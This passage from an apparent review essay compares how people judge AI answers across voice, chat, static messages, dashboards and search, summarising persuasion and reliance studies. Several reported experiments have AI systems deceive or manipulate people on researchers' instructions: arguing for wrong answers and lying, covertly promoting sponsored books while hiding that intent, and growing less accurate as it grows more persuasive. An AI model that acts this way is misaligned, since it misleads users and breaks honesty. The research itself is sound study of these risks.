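The students chose for themselves whether to speak or type, so it is hard to tell what effect the format itself had. Jain and Wang partly addressed this by comparing each student's spoken debates with the same student's typed ones and allowing for differences between topics. They could do this because 92% of the students used both formats, and students switched formats between consecutive debates about half the time. But a student may have chosen to talk on days when she had plenty to say, or to type when she was tired. Jain and Wang also call the spoken format "Walk-and-Talk", so some students may have been out walking, away from their notes.

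A wider range of ideas could help scrutiny. A patient who talks freely may mention a third medicine that she would not have bothered to type, or think of a new kind of objection. But catching an error often requires staying on one point until it is settled, which is closer to what the typists did. Jain and Wang say that their measure captures breadth and not the quality of arguments. They didn't plant any errors in the AI's side of the debate, so the study can't show which group would have caught more.

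### Small trials of AI voices

Two experiments on AI voices come closer to measuring persuasion, but both are small. *Future You* (Albrecht, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025) split 92 people into four groups. Three groups spent about seven minutes with an AI version of their future selves, which was either a text chatbot, a voice or a talking avatar with an aged version of their own face. The fourth talked to a neutral voice chatbot. Ratings of the conversation, including its persuasiveness, did not differ significantly between text, voice and avatar.

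That is weak evidence that the formats are equally persuasive. With about 23 people in each group, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations, and a lower chance of detecting anything smaller. To have the same chance of detecting an effect of 0.1, the size that political videos had on agreement, it would need nearly 1,600 people per group. The experiment also measured persuasiveness by how compelling people found the conversation, not by how far it changed their beliefs, and a future self makes few claims that anyone can check. The format did affect what people talked about. Careers dominated the text chats, while people who used the voice or the avatar spent more time on personal reflection.

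*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which people rated their agreement with a claim, such as "Social media are making people stupid", and then discussed it with GPT-5, which argued against their view. In the audio version, 24 people could speak to the AI and hear its replies. Their beliefs moved significantly further than those of people who had discussed an unrelated topic (p = 0.002). An AI can evidently persuade by voice, but this comparison doesn't show whether voice is more persuasive than text.

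The audio group also saw a transcript during the conversation. No group listened without one, so the transcript's effect is unknown.

### What a transcript could repair

None of these studies reliably measures how much of the harm from voice comes from listeners being unable to go back over the words. The best clue is that Chaiken's listeners understood less than readers mainly when the message was difficult, which is when people most need to reread. However, readers could also slow down for hard sentences, so pace may explain some of the difference.

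ChatGPT's typed answers stayed available longer than Alexa's spoken ones, but they improved discernment significantly in only one of the two experiments. The comparison therefore doesn't establish whether people judge an AI's answers better by reading them than by listening to them.

A transcript should help most with details that are easy to miss or forget, such as doses, drug names and exceptions to a rule. It may do little to reduce the influence of a likeable voice, since the patient still hears it. It also helps only if she reads it, and people often use voice assistants because their eyes or hands are busy. Someone who is cooking won't scroll back to compare two numbers. Reading along while the voice continues could also be distracting.

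An experiment with planted errors could test this by adding two groups to the usual comparison of readers and listeners. One group would see a transcript while listening, and the other would get it afterwards. If people caught more errors when they got the transcript afterwards, it would be better for a voice assistant to send the text after it finishes speaking, when the user can give it their full attention.

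## Persuasion trials: conversations compared with static messages

In a persuasion trial, people rate how much they agree with a statement, then either chat with an AI that argues for or against it or read a static message, and then rate it again. Those who chat can ask questions and object, unlike people who watched recordings of ChatGPT. But most of the trials measure how much opinions change rather than scrutiny, and only a few use claims with known answers.

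### Does conversation move people more?

The largest trial, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), found conversation clearly more persuasive than static messages. In three experiments, almost 77,000 adults in the UK discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. The AI argued for a set position for two to ten turns, and conversations averaged nine minutes. In two of the experiments, some people instead read a 200-word message by GPT-4o or GPT-4.5.

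A conversation with GPT-4o moved people 2.94 points further on a 100-point agreement scale than its static message did, a 41% larger effect. For GPT-4.5, the difference was 3.60 points, or 52%. The messages alone must therefore have moved people by about seven points. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

Smaller trials have mostly found no difference. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, had GPT-4 try to change the minds of 3,681 Americans about immigration or about teachers' political views in the classroom. Some people read a single message, either generic or tailored to them. Others had a six-turn conversation in which the AI either argued its case or used motivational interviewing, a counselling technique that helps people find their own reasons to change. All four approaches moved attitudes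 by about 2.5 to 4 points, and neither kind of conversation clearly beat the generic message.

The result reported by Hackenburg and colleagues may be compatible with those of smaller studies, although they say it contrasts sharply with them. Argyle and colleagues' design could reliably detect differences of two points or more. If conversation makes a message 41% to 52% more persuasive, it would add only one or two points to an effect of 2.5 to 4 points, and their experiments could easily have missed that.

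In *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?*, Havin and Kleinman (2025) describe an even smaller experiment, run in Hebrew. They asked people five yes-or-no questions, such as whether the state should tax fatty foods. Fifty people then discussed the questions with a GPT-4 bot on Telegram, while another fifty read a paragraph by the bot on each question. The first group changed 19.2% of their answers (48 of 250) and the second changed 18.4% (46 of 250). The margin of error on that difference is about seven percentage points either way, so the experiment can't rule out a sizeable advantage for either format. They also counted every changed answer, even when the bot had agreed with the person from the start.

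Two health trials compared chatbots with longer or more professional texts. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent*, recruited 915 Americans who had never been screened for colorectal cancer. Each participant either chatted with GPT-4.1, read one message that it had tailored to their age and gender, read material by medical experts, or read an unrelated short story. Compared with the story, the chat raised people's intention to take a stool test by 13.8 points out of 100, the AI's message by 12.9 and the experts' text by 7.5. For colonoscopies, neither AI format raised intention more than the experts' text did.

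The difference between the chat and the AI's message was not significant, although people spent three minutes longer on the chat. This doesn't prove that the two are equally effective. For stool tests, the 90% confidence interval ran from 3.1 points in favour of the message to 4.8 points in favour of the chat, slightly beyond the 4.3-point limit the researchers had set for equivalence.

Scheffler's *Testing AI Against Public Health's Existing Tools* describes the other trial, which involved nearly 1,300 parents in the United States, Britain and Canada who were hesitant about vaccinating their children against HPV, a virus that can cause cancer. Some chatted with an AI for at least three minutes, and others spent at least three minutes reading material from public health agencies. Both groups became more willing to vaccinate than parents who received nothing, by about the same amount, but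 after 45 days the readers were more willing than either of the other groups. The agencies may have written better material than the chatbot did, or parents may have gone back to the web pages, which were still available.

### Extra turns or extra content

Conversation showed its clearest advantage over a text that takes about a minute to read. A nine-minute chat contains far more material. The chatbot in the colorectal trial, for example, wrote an average of 1,226 words per conversation, six times the length of the political messages. A longer article might have narrowed the difference in persuasion.

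Hackenburg and colleagues found evidence that content matters. They randomly assigned the AI one of eight strategies, including storytelling, appeals to the person's moral values, and supplying as many facts as possible. Supplying facts was the most persuasive strategy, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the AI was told only to be as persuasive as it could. Across strategies, each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion. The number of claims, which the researchers call information density, accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between all the versions of the AI they tested. Tailoring arguments to the person added less than half a point.

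The rate of 0.30 points per claim also suggests that content may not explain all of conversation's advantage. At that rate, GPT-4o would have needed about ten more claims in conversation than in its message to gain its 2.94-point advantage. Even the most persuasive version of GPT-4o in the trial made fewer than ten claims per conversation unless it was told to concentrate on information. This calculation is rough because the rate comes from comparing strategies and may not apply when comparing conversations with messages.

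A later experiment kept the conversation format but limited how much the AI could write. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while champion debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. After the debaters had practised against the AI and studied its methods, it still led by 4.1 points. When the researchers made it write about 51 words per reply, at a debater's speed, its lead disappeared.

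The restricted AI was also 4.2 points less persuasive than the unrestricted one, although conversations with both lasted about six turns. Shorter and slower replies therefore reduced persuasion at least as much as removing conversation had with GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. But the restriction changed length and speed together, so some of the drop may have come from people waiting 90 seconds for a short answer.

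The opposite approach keeps the content the same and changes the format. *Games That Teach, Chats That Convince* (Alavi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this with 43 people, who learned the same five facts about recycling or public transport from an essay, a chatbot or a text-based game. In the chat group, 11 of 14 people said afterwards that the topic had become more important to them, compared with 4 of the 14 who read the essay. The chat group also rated their learning highest. Those ratings were a poor guide to knowledge, because people who played the game rated their learning lower than essay readers did but scored higher on a quiz the next day.

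In one exchange from that study, the chatbot told a participant that the average commuter saves more than $10,000 a year by using public transport instead of driving. The participant accepted the figure with little resistance, called it shocking and started planning to buy a laptop and a phone.

### What moves conspiracy believers

Conversation could also persuade because it makes people feel heard, or because they regard an AI as neutral. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) removed one feature at a time from conversations about conspiracy theories, to separate these explanations from the effect of evidence. Participants described a theory they believed, explained why, and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. An AI then tried to talk them out of it.

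| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| The AI is told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| The AI is told to be brief | 13.8 |
| Participants are told that it is a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants are told that the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| The AI is told to use no evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last version did clearly worse than the standard one. Without evidence, the AI relied on analogies, stories and emotional appeals, such as asking people who doubted the official account of 9/11 to think of the victims. It was as friendly as before but far less persuasive. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least six or seven points, so the other changes may have had smaller effects.

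The brief version used half as many words as the standard one and about a third fewer claims, 17.7 instead of 26.2. If each claim were worth 0.30 points, as in the political trial, the AI's effect should have fallen by about 2.6 points. Instead it rose by 2.7, with a 95% credible interval from a fall of 1.5 to a rise of 6.9. Costello and colleagues suggest that persuasion may depend on finding the right counterevidence, not on supplying a lot of it. That is plausible for conspiracy theories, where a believer may rely on one or two arguments that a specific fact can answer. For example, photographs of a flag that seems to wave on the moon look less suspicious once someone explains that a rod held it out.

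The second experiment tested whether the evidence has to come in a conversation. Belief fell by 14.6 points after a full conversation, 11.8 after a single message and 1.4 after a chat about something unrelated, such as cats and dogs. The single message had an estimated 79% of the conversation's effect (credible interval 58% to 101%). Further turns may help, but one message produced most of the effect.

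However, the AI wrote the single message after reading the participant's own reasons for believing the theory, so the message was tailored in a way that a leaflet written in advance for everyone could not be. It differed from a conversation only in that the participant could not reply.

*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) compares conversation with a document of that kind. Just after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, and again after the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, people discussed their suspicions about the event with an AI, read a list of the facts known so far, or chatted about something else. An earlier version of the paper covers 789 Americans after the first event. In that study, the debunking conversation reduced belief by 0.38 standard deviations compared with the other two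 groups combined, so the figure doesn't show whether the conversation reduced belief more than the list alone, or by how much. Any advantage over the list could also come from answering people's particular suspicions, as the tailored message did, rather than from the back-and-forth.

Comparing an AI that uses evidence with one that doesn't also helps show whether people scrutinize what they are told, much like the older method of comparing strong arguments with weak ones. In conversation, people changed their beliefs almost three times as much when the AI gave them evidence as when it didn't, so they were not simply agreeing with whatever a friendly chatbot said. In an earlier experiment by the same team, people who scored higher on open-minded thinking also changed their beliefs more. That would be odd if the AI persuaded people by getting them to stop thinking, although they took the test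 about 12 days after the conversation. But there was no evidence-free version of the single message. If readers had completely ignored such a message, the 3.8-point change from the evidence-free chat would look more like a weakness of conversation.

People can also respond to evidence without checking it. Someone who has never heard that the flag had a rod can see why a rod would matter, but she can't tell from the conversation whether there was one.

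### More persuasive and less accurate

In the political trial, the AI often got its facts wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues used a model with web search to rate the accuracy of more than 466,000 claims from the conversations, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. By these ratings, 81% of the claims were more accurate than not. The most persuasive versions of the AI tended to be less accurate.

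- When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other strategies. For GPT-4.5, the share fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.
- The same version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the one from August 2024, but the share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower.
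- The researchers trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would persuade people most. Choosing replies this way made the smaller open models 2.3 points more persuasive and reduced their accuracy by 2.2 points.

The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and strategy would shift people's views by 15.9 points. Under those conditions, the AI made 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with an average of 5.6 claims, of which 16% were inaccurate. A person would therefore encounter between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation, instead of about one.

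The falsehoods don't seem to have made the AI more persuasive. One model became no more convincing when told to make up information, but this is a weak test because its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. More likely, the errors appeared because an AI pushed to produce many supporting facts runs out of good ones. If people had caught most of the errors and held them against the AI, the extra claims should have backfired. They didn't, so any checking people did was too weak to cancel out the benefit of making more claims.

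The trade-off isn't inevitable. In the colorectal trial, two clinicians reviewed a sample of 100 AI messages, half of them from the chatbot, and found them all accurate. That AI was arguing for something doctors recommend and had plenty of true facts to use, whereas the political AI had to defend whichever position the researchers gave it. The political AI's accuracy figures come from conversations, so they don't show whether a long article written under the same instructions would contain fewer errors.

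### Sponsored books

When an AI is used to sell something, people may need to notice that it is steering them. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 frequent readers of e-books chose a book to receive after the study. The researchers had secretly picked a random fifth of the catalogue as "sponsored". Some participants used an ordinary search page and others talked to one of five advanced AI models. Afterwards, they said whether they had noticed any bias and which books they thought the system had favoured.

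| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first but described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, the AI promotes sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, the AI promotes them but hides its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The detection score measures what share of the books a person named were sponsored. Scores were low mainly because most people noticed no bias and so scored zero. When the AI promoted books openly, only 22.3% reported any bias, but those who did usually named the right books.

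Replacing the search page with a chatbot made little difference on its own. The rise from 22.4% to 26.8% was not significant, and choosing at random would have given 20%. The rate jumped to 61.2% when the AI promoted the books. But nobody in the experiment read a promotional text for the same books on a fixed page, so the effect of the sales pitch can't be separated from the effect of delivering it in conversation.

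It is also hard to say how many people chose badly, because there is no correct choice of book. People could keep their book or take a dollar instead, and those who had heard a sales pitch kept it about as often as the others. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points in each of the three versions with promotion. Most people who had wanted their book still wanted it, but they had failed to scrutinise the AI.

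Telling people about the promotion reduced the share choosing sponsored books by an estimated 5.7 points. This drop was not statistically significant, though the data are compatible with a drop of up to about 12 points. In the conspiracy experiments, telling people that the AI would try to change their minds reduced its effect by an estimated 1.8 points, which was also compatible with no change.

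A disclosure like this may fail because people are right to consider solid evidence against a conspiracy theory, even when the AI presenting it is trying to persuade them. Disclosure should have mattered more with the books, since how strongly the AI recommended a book depended on a random draw. The labels showed people which recommendations to doubt, but not which of the AI's reasons were weak or which better book it hadn't mentioned.

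Hiding the persuasive intent reduced both detection and sales, presumably because a subtle AI can't persuade as forcefully. A company may still find this worthwhile, since four in ten people chose a sponsored book, twice the rate expected by chance, and hardly anyone could tell which books the AI had favoured.

### An adviser that is always wrong

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people could tell an AI's true claims from its false ones, which none of these trials did. They used questions about science, logic and probability, each with two possible answers.

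In their third experiment, 420 psychology students answered 30 questions and then received advice on five of them. Some discussed each question with an AI for up to five minutes. Others saw only a hint that named one of the options without giving reasons, such as "The correct answer is [option]." On the first four questions, the AI was either always right or always wrong, and half of the students learned the correct answer after each one. On the fifth, the AI contradicted the correct answer that the student had been surest of. Students' average confidence in that answer had been 95%.

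The table shows how many students gave up that correct answer.

| Advice | The AI had always been right | The AI had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with correct answers shown | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, without them | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, with correct answers shown | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, without them | 19% | 16% |

Overall, 42% of students gave in after a conversation and 17% after a hint, so by the usual measure, overreliance was much higher after conversation. Students who saw the correct answers learned to distrust a bad adviser, but those who didn't see them followed it about as often as a good one. Users rarely get this feedback in an ordinary chat. A patient who follows wrong advice about two drugs may learn that it was wrong only after she faints, or not at all.

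The first four questions can be used to compare discernment, because the AI was right for some students and wrong for others. Among students who didn't see the correct answers and had initially disagreed with the AI, 81% accepted its answer after a conversation when it was true and 48% when it was false. For hints, the figures were 25% and 32%. The signal detection formulas give a d′ of about 0.93 and a c of −0.41 for the conversations. For the hints, they give a d′ of −0.21, which is close to no discernment, and a c of 0.57. Conversation made students much more willing to accept the AI's answers and better at telling when it was right.

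The overreliance figures don't show that improvement. It may have occurred because an AI that argues for a wrong answer has to give reasons, and a student who knows some physics may scrutinise them and find the flaw. Jones and colleagues suggest that discussion may expose the strengths of a correct position.

The gain in discernment needs more testing because it comes from an exploratory analysis, and the AIs that gave true answers had also been right all along. More importantly, the hint gave no reasons, so a written explanation might have helped students just as much. In that case, the benefit would come from the reasons and not from being able to reply. To find out, researchers would need to show some students the AI's best argument as a fixed text.

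The advantage of true answers also depended on students knowing something about the question. It disappeared on the last question of the first two experiments, which was one the student had been least sure about. In the first experiment, the AI persuaded 76% of students when it was right and 82% when it was wrong, not a significant difference. In the second, where nobody saw the correct answers, 89% adopted the answer of an AI that had been wrong four times in a row, even though they rated it as wrong more often than students with a reliable AI rated theirs (4.0 compared with 3.0 on a seven-point scale). A patient who knows nothing about verapamil is more like these students than the ones who were 95% sure.

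Students who did realise that the AI was unreliable could not tell why. In the first experiment, they thought a consistently wrong AI was about as likely to have made honest mistakes as to have been told to mislead them. In fact, the researchers had told it to argue for the wrong answers and had allowed it to lie.

Human advisers were less convincing than GPT-5 and may have been easier to see through. In the fourth experiment, other participants advised some people in place of the AI. On the last question, these human advisers persuaded 65% of people when arguing for a true answer and 33% when arguing for a false one, compared with 78% and 63% for GPT-5. The gap between true and false answers was therefore 32 points for humans and 15 for GPT-5, but this difference was not statistically significant. If the difference is real, a fluent AI may not give some of the clues that a struggling human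 does.

### After the help ends

Conversations with an AI might also affect how well people judge claims without it. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) followed 67 people for a month. In three sessions, participants judged whether news headlines with pictures were real or fake, discussed them with an AI and judged them again. They then judged new items alone.

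Accuracy rose by 21 points on average with the AI's help. Accuracy on the new items was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. People got worse at spotting fakes, but their accuracy on real items barely changed. As in the Polish study of health claims, this looks more like a loss of discernment than a general rise in trust, unless people were already recognising nearly all of the real items.

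The cause is uncertain, though. Everyone used the AI, so there was no comparison group without it. People may have grown bored by the third session, or the later items may have been harder, since each person judged only a handful at a time. Of the 105 people who began, 28 dropped out and the researchers excluded another 10. Even if the AI caused the decline, conversation may not have been responsible, because a label that said "fake" might have encouraged people to rely on it just as much.

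The AI in this study gave good advice because the researchers had removed the items it misclassified in testing. People were right to follow it during the session, but doing so may have given them little practice at finding the signs of a fake themselves. The transcripts offer some support for this. When the AI asked guiding questions, people did worse on fake items during the conversation, but those questions were associated with better detection later, when people worked alone. The correlations were modest (−0.18 and 0.29) and came from a small sample, but they suggest that the chatbot that most improves people's answers during a session may not be the one that teaches them most. They also fit Mercier and Sperber's view that people reason better when somebody makes them defend their answers.

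## Decisions made with a fallible AI: chat compared with dashboards and written guides

Unlike most persuasion trials, research on AI-assisted decisions can often show whether people were right to change their minds, because it uses cases with known answers and an AI that sometimes gets them wrong. It also compares chat with realistic alternatives, such as a dashboard of charts, a written guide or a page of search results.

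### Measuring when people give way

In the usual experiment, a person first answers a question alone, such as whether two drugs are safe to take together. She then sees the AI's answer, often with an explanation, and may change hers. Because researchers know her first answer, they can tell advice she followed from advice she already agreed with.

*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) describes two measures, devised by Schemmer and colleagues, for cases where the person and the AI disagree at first.

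- Relative AI reliance covers the cases where she was wrong and the AI was right. It is the share of them in which she switched to the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance covers the cases where she was right and the AI was wrong. It is the share of them in which she kept her answer.

A perfect judge of advice would score 1 on both. Suppose a pharmacy student judges 20 pairs of drugs with an AI that is right about 14 of them.

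| At first | Pairs | After the advice | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| She is wrong, the AI is right | 6 | She switches on 3 | Relative AI reliance 0.50 |
| She is right, the AI is wrong | 4 | She holds firm on 1 | Relative self-reliance 0.25 |
| Both are right | 8 | No change | Not counted |
| Both are wrong | 2 | No change | Not counted |

She had 12 right answers before the advice and 12 after it. Her overall accuracy doesn't show that the advice corrected three of her mistakes and led her to make three new ones.

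In signal detection terms, relative AI reliance is the share of good advice people accept after initially disagreeing with the AI, and one minus relative self-reliance is the share of bad advice they accept in the same situation. A format that raises relative AI reliance and lowers relative self-reliance may only have made people more willing to defer. If it lowers relative self-reliance without raising relative AI reliance, they have probably become worse at telling good advice from bad.

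*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of ways to measure reliance, shows that neither measure covers the last row of the table. If the student and the AI both wrongly think two drugs are safe, and she finds the mistake while reading the AI's explanation, she has scrutinised it very well, but her score doesn't rise on either measure.

### The same explanations in a dashboard and in a chat

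He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, used both measures to compare a dashboard with several kinds of chat. (XAI, or explainable AI, means methods for showing why a system reached its verdict.) In the study, 306 people decided whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy, using eleven facts such as income and credit history. The AI was right about seven of the ten, while people working alone in a pilot were right about six.

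One of the five groups saw only the AI's verdict. The other four could also consult five kinds of explanation, including a chart of the facts that had counted most and the smallest change to the application that would reverse the verdict. One of these groups used a dashboard with tabs, one used a scripted chat with buttons for questions, and one typed their own questions to an agent running on GPT-4. The last group used a scripted chat that also pointed them back to the facts they had named as most important to their own decision.

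| Version | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Accuracy | Minutes spent on the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 0.35 | 0.57 | 62% | 22 |
| Dashboard | 0.50 | 0.29 | 65% | 34 |
| Scripted chat | 0.60 | 0.23 | 67% | 52 |
| Scripted chat with pointers | 0.52 | 0.26 | 64% | 45 |
| Language-model agent | 0.48 | 0.11 | 63% | 62 |

The dashboard alone cut self-reliance from 0.57 to 0.29, so much of the damage happened without any conversation. Other work suggests that explanations often have this effect. The review *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) found that explanations had often failed to help people follow an AI only when it was right, and had sometimes made them worse at this. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance and lowered relative self-reliance, though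 the estimates were imprecise. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found a milder effect. Explanations increased the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%, but people overruled wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%).

Putting the dashboard's explanations into a scripted chat made no significant difference to either measure. Users of the agent, however, held firm against wrong advice significantly less often than dashboard users did, and they were no better at accepting good advice. When they disagreed with the AI, they gave way to 89% of its wrong verdicts and 48% of its right ones, compared with 71% and 50% for dashboard users. This looks like worse judgment about which verdicts to accept, not just greater trust.

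There are several reasons to be careful with that result. The AI made only three mistakes, so each person's self-reliance score rests on three decisions at most. Someone who was never right where the AI was wrong has no score unless the researchers assign one, and that choice could shift the averages. All five groups deferred to wrong verdicts more often than to right ones, perhaps because the model had high confidence in two of its three wrong verdicts. He and colleagues added the agent as a follow-up, outside their preregistered plan. The agent's results differed significantly from the dashboard's but not from those of the scripted chats.

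The agent also changed which explanations people saw. People using it opened the charts of how one fact generally affects verdicts an average of 3.6 times, compared with about 14 times in the scripted chats, but they used several other explanations more. Some asked the agent, "Do you think the loan application is creditworthy?" If it agreed with the verdict, this may have felt like a second opinion, although it came from the same system.

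Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (p = .059). Anyone who had copied the AI every time would have scored 70%, more than the average in any group. Deferring to the AI was therefore a reasonable way to earn the bonus of five pence per correct decision, though it would be a poor approach for someone a bank had hired to catch the AI's mistakes.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

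He and colleagues suspect that explanations gave people an illusion of explanatory depth, the belief that they understood how something works better than they did. A patient might read that Paxlovid slows the body's removal of verapamil and feel that she understands the interaction. If she can't then say whether a lower dose would help or how long the effect lasts, she has understood less than she thought. A fluent chat could strengthen this feeling of understanding, because every question gets an answer that makes sense.

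The study didn't measure this illusion directly. Researchers could do so by asking people to rate how well they understand the AI, having them predict its decisions on new applicants, and then asking them to rate their understanding again. A drop in the ratings would show that people had overestimated their understanding.

The measurements He and colleagues did take partly fit the idea. People who found the explanations more useful were less likely to stick with their own judgment when it was right (r = −0.30). The agent's users followed the AI's mistakes more than dashboard users did, and they also scored lowest on understanding of the features, which the researchers measured by comparing the three facts people relied on with the facts that most influenced the AI's verdicts.

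However, that score partly measures agreement with the AI. Someone who knew which facts the AI relied on, but had good reason to rely on others, would get a low score. People with high scores were also less likely to hold firm, by about the same amount as people who found the explanations useful. The agent's users reported slightly less trust in the AI than the dashboard's users did, though not significantly. That is odd if an inflated sense of understanding made them defer. They may instead have deferred because they were tired. The researchers had set the basic pay of £4 for a study of about 30 minutes, but the agent's users spent an hour on it.

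Explanations also differ from evidence. For the patient, an account of how the drugs interact is an explanation, while a published case of the interaction is evidence. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied more on the AI tended to use its explanations more, while those who used the underlying evidence tended to rely on the AI less. The study can't show which came first, since people who were already wary of the AI may have gone looking for evidence.

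### Chats that helped or made no difference

Earlier results were more encouraging. In 2023, Slack and colleagues presented TalkToModel, which let people question a prediction model in ordinary language. According to He and colleagues, most participants preferred it to the alternative and performed better with it. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026) cites TalkToModel among early studies in which people answered questions about a model faster and understood the model better than with static displays.

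These findings are compatible with those of He and colleagues, because learning what a model does is a different task from deciding when to overrule it. A user may quickly learn from a chat that income counted most in a verdict, but whether it should have counted most depends on the applicant.

Kruschel and colleagues tested whether people could find a model's weaknesses. They trained a model to predict hourly bike rentals on too little data, so that it made visible mistakes, such as predicting more rentals in high winds. They told 42 people that the model was imperfect and showed them charts of how each factor affected its predictions. The model was badly wrong in half of the 16 practice cases, and people saw the true figures afterwards. Some could ask a chat assistant for help with the charts, and others could consult a written list of questions and answers. Everyone then made new predictions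 without help.

| Measure | Chat assistant | Written guide |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in predicted rentals | 100.7 | 97.9 |
| Questions about the model answered correctly | 50% | 47% |
| Weak spots correctly identified (17% by guessing) | 34% | 31% |

None of these differences was significant. Both groups beat the model, whose average error was 120.6. With about 21 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference, so the researchers are too confident when they doubt that a much larger sample would change the result. They base that doubt on how small the observed differences were.

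People also made little use of either kind of help, so the comparison tests the effect of having a chat available more than the effect of using it. Everyone also received feedback during practice, which may matter so much that the format of the help makes little difference. In the experiments with an adviser that was always wrong, students who saw the correct answers learned to distrust it whether it chatted or only gave hints.

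*Towards Human-AI Deliberation* (2024) reports an experiment in which people made better decisions with a chat designed to make them argue than with conventional explanations. The task was to predict whether a university would admit an applicant. The person first says how much each part of the application counts for or against admission. The AI then gives its own figures, points out where the two sets differ and asks for reasons. For example, the person may think the grades lower the applicant's chances by 5%, while the AI estimates that the grades raise them by 13%. If the person argues well, the AI can change its figures.

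In the loan study, the scripted chat with pointers also drew attention to people's own criteria, but it didn't help. It never required people to defend those criteria, and under Mercier and Sperber's theory, defending them is what should matter. The comparison between the two studies is loose, though, because the admissions researchers had picked difficult cases on which the AI was right only about half the time. Ignoring an adviser that poor does no harm on average. A system that encourages people to argue might look worse with an AI that is right 95% of the time, since people would reject more good advice.

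### Chat search compared with web search

Chat probably replaces a page of search results more often than any other document. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) had 90 Americans choose between pairs of cars for a delivery business. The better car was the one with more cargo space for its length. Some participants used a search engine that returned links, and others used a GPT-3.5 tool that wrote out an answer.

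On the first four pairs, the two groups were about equally accurate (95% with the AI and 92% with the search engine), and people with the AI took half as long. The fifth pair included a Toyota 4Runner, for which the model tended to give the cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down. Accuracy on that pair was 93% with the search engine and 47% with the AI.

Of the 51 people who used the AI, 30 asked it only one question about the last pair of cars. The tool misled 23 of them, who all chose the wrong car, and the seven who received a correct answer all chose the right one. Nobody who got the wrong figure asked about it again, although it was strangely small for such a large car. Afterwards, people who had used the AI rated it as reliable as others rated the search engine. In a second experiment, where the tool highlighted doubtful figures in colour, many more people asked a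 follow-up question.

This is strong evidence that people didn't check, but it doesn't show that web searchers were more careful, since they may never have come across the mistake. It also doesn't show that conversation was to blame. The published version, *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (2025), explains that the researchers deliberately prevented the tool from holding a conversation, so that any difference would come from the kind of answer. The tool refused questions that referred to earlier ones, so people were accepting an error in a short document that an AI had written for them.

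Trials comparing real chatbots with search engines have mostly found similar average accuracy. In NIM's *How Generative AI Is Transforming Consumer Decision Making*, 1,503 Americans used either ChatGPT or Google to pick the best of three smartphones or theme parks, and could also visit other sites. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) summarises two other studies. In one, by Kaiser and colleagues, ChatGPT users visited fewer websites than Google users but chose no worse. In the other, by Liang and colleagues, people did equally well with Microsoft's Bing Chat and Bing Search over 24 tasks but felt more successful with the chat.

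Similar average accuracy can hide differences in how well people do when the AI is wrong. In a study by Si and colleagues, which Yazan and colleagues also summarise, people who checked claims with ChatGPT's help were faster than people who read Wikipedia passages and about as accurate overall, but they did worse on the claims that ChatGPT explained wrongly. If an AI is right often enough, the time saved may be worth those mistakes.

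### Who checks a chatbot's answers

Yazan and colleagues tested what people do in practice when they can check a chatbot's answers by searching the web. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with a chatbot's answer. Three of the answers were right and three were wrong. Participants could open a web search with a button or use any other source, and a browser extension recorded which pages they opened. The researchers had to write five of the questions themselves because newer models could answer most of the published questions that older models had got wrong.

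Whether people checked an answer depended far more on the person than on the answer. Eighty-two people opened a non-AI source on all six questions, and 63 never opened one. People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to look elsewhere. The correctness of the chatbot's answer had no detectable effect on whether people checked it. They opened more ordinary web pages when they thought a question was hard for a chatbot, but that belief also led them to reject correct answers.

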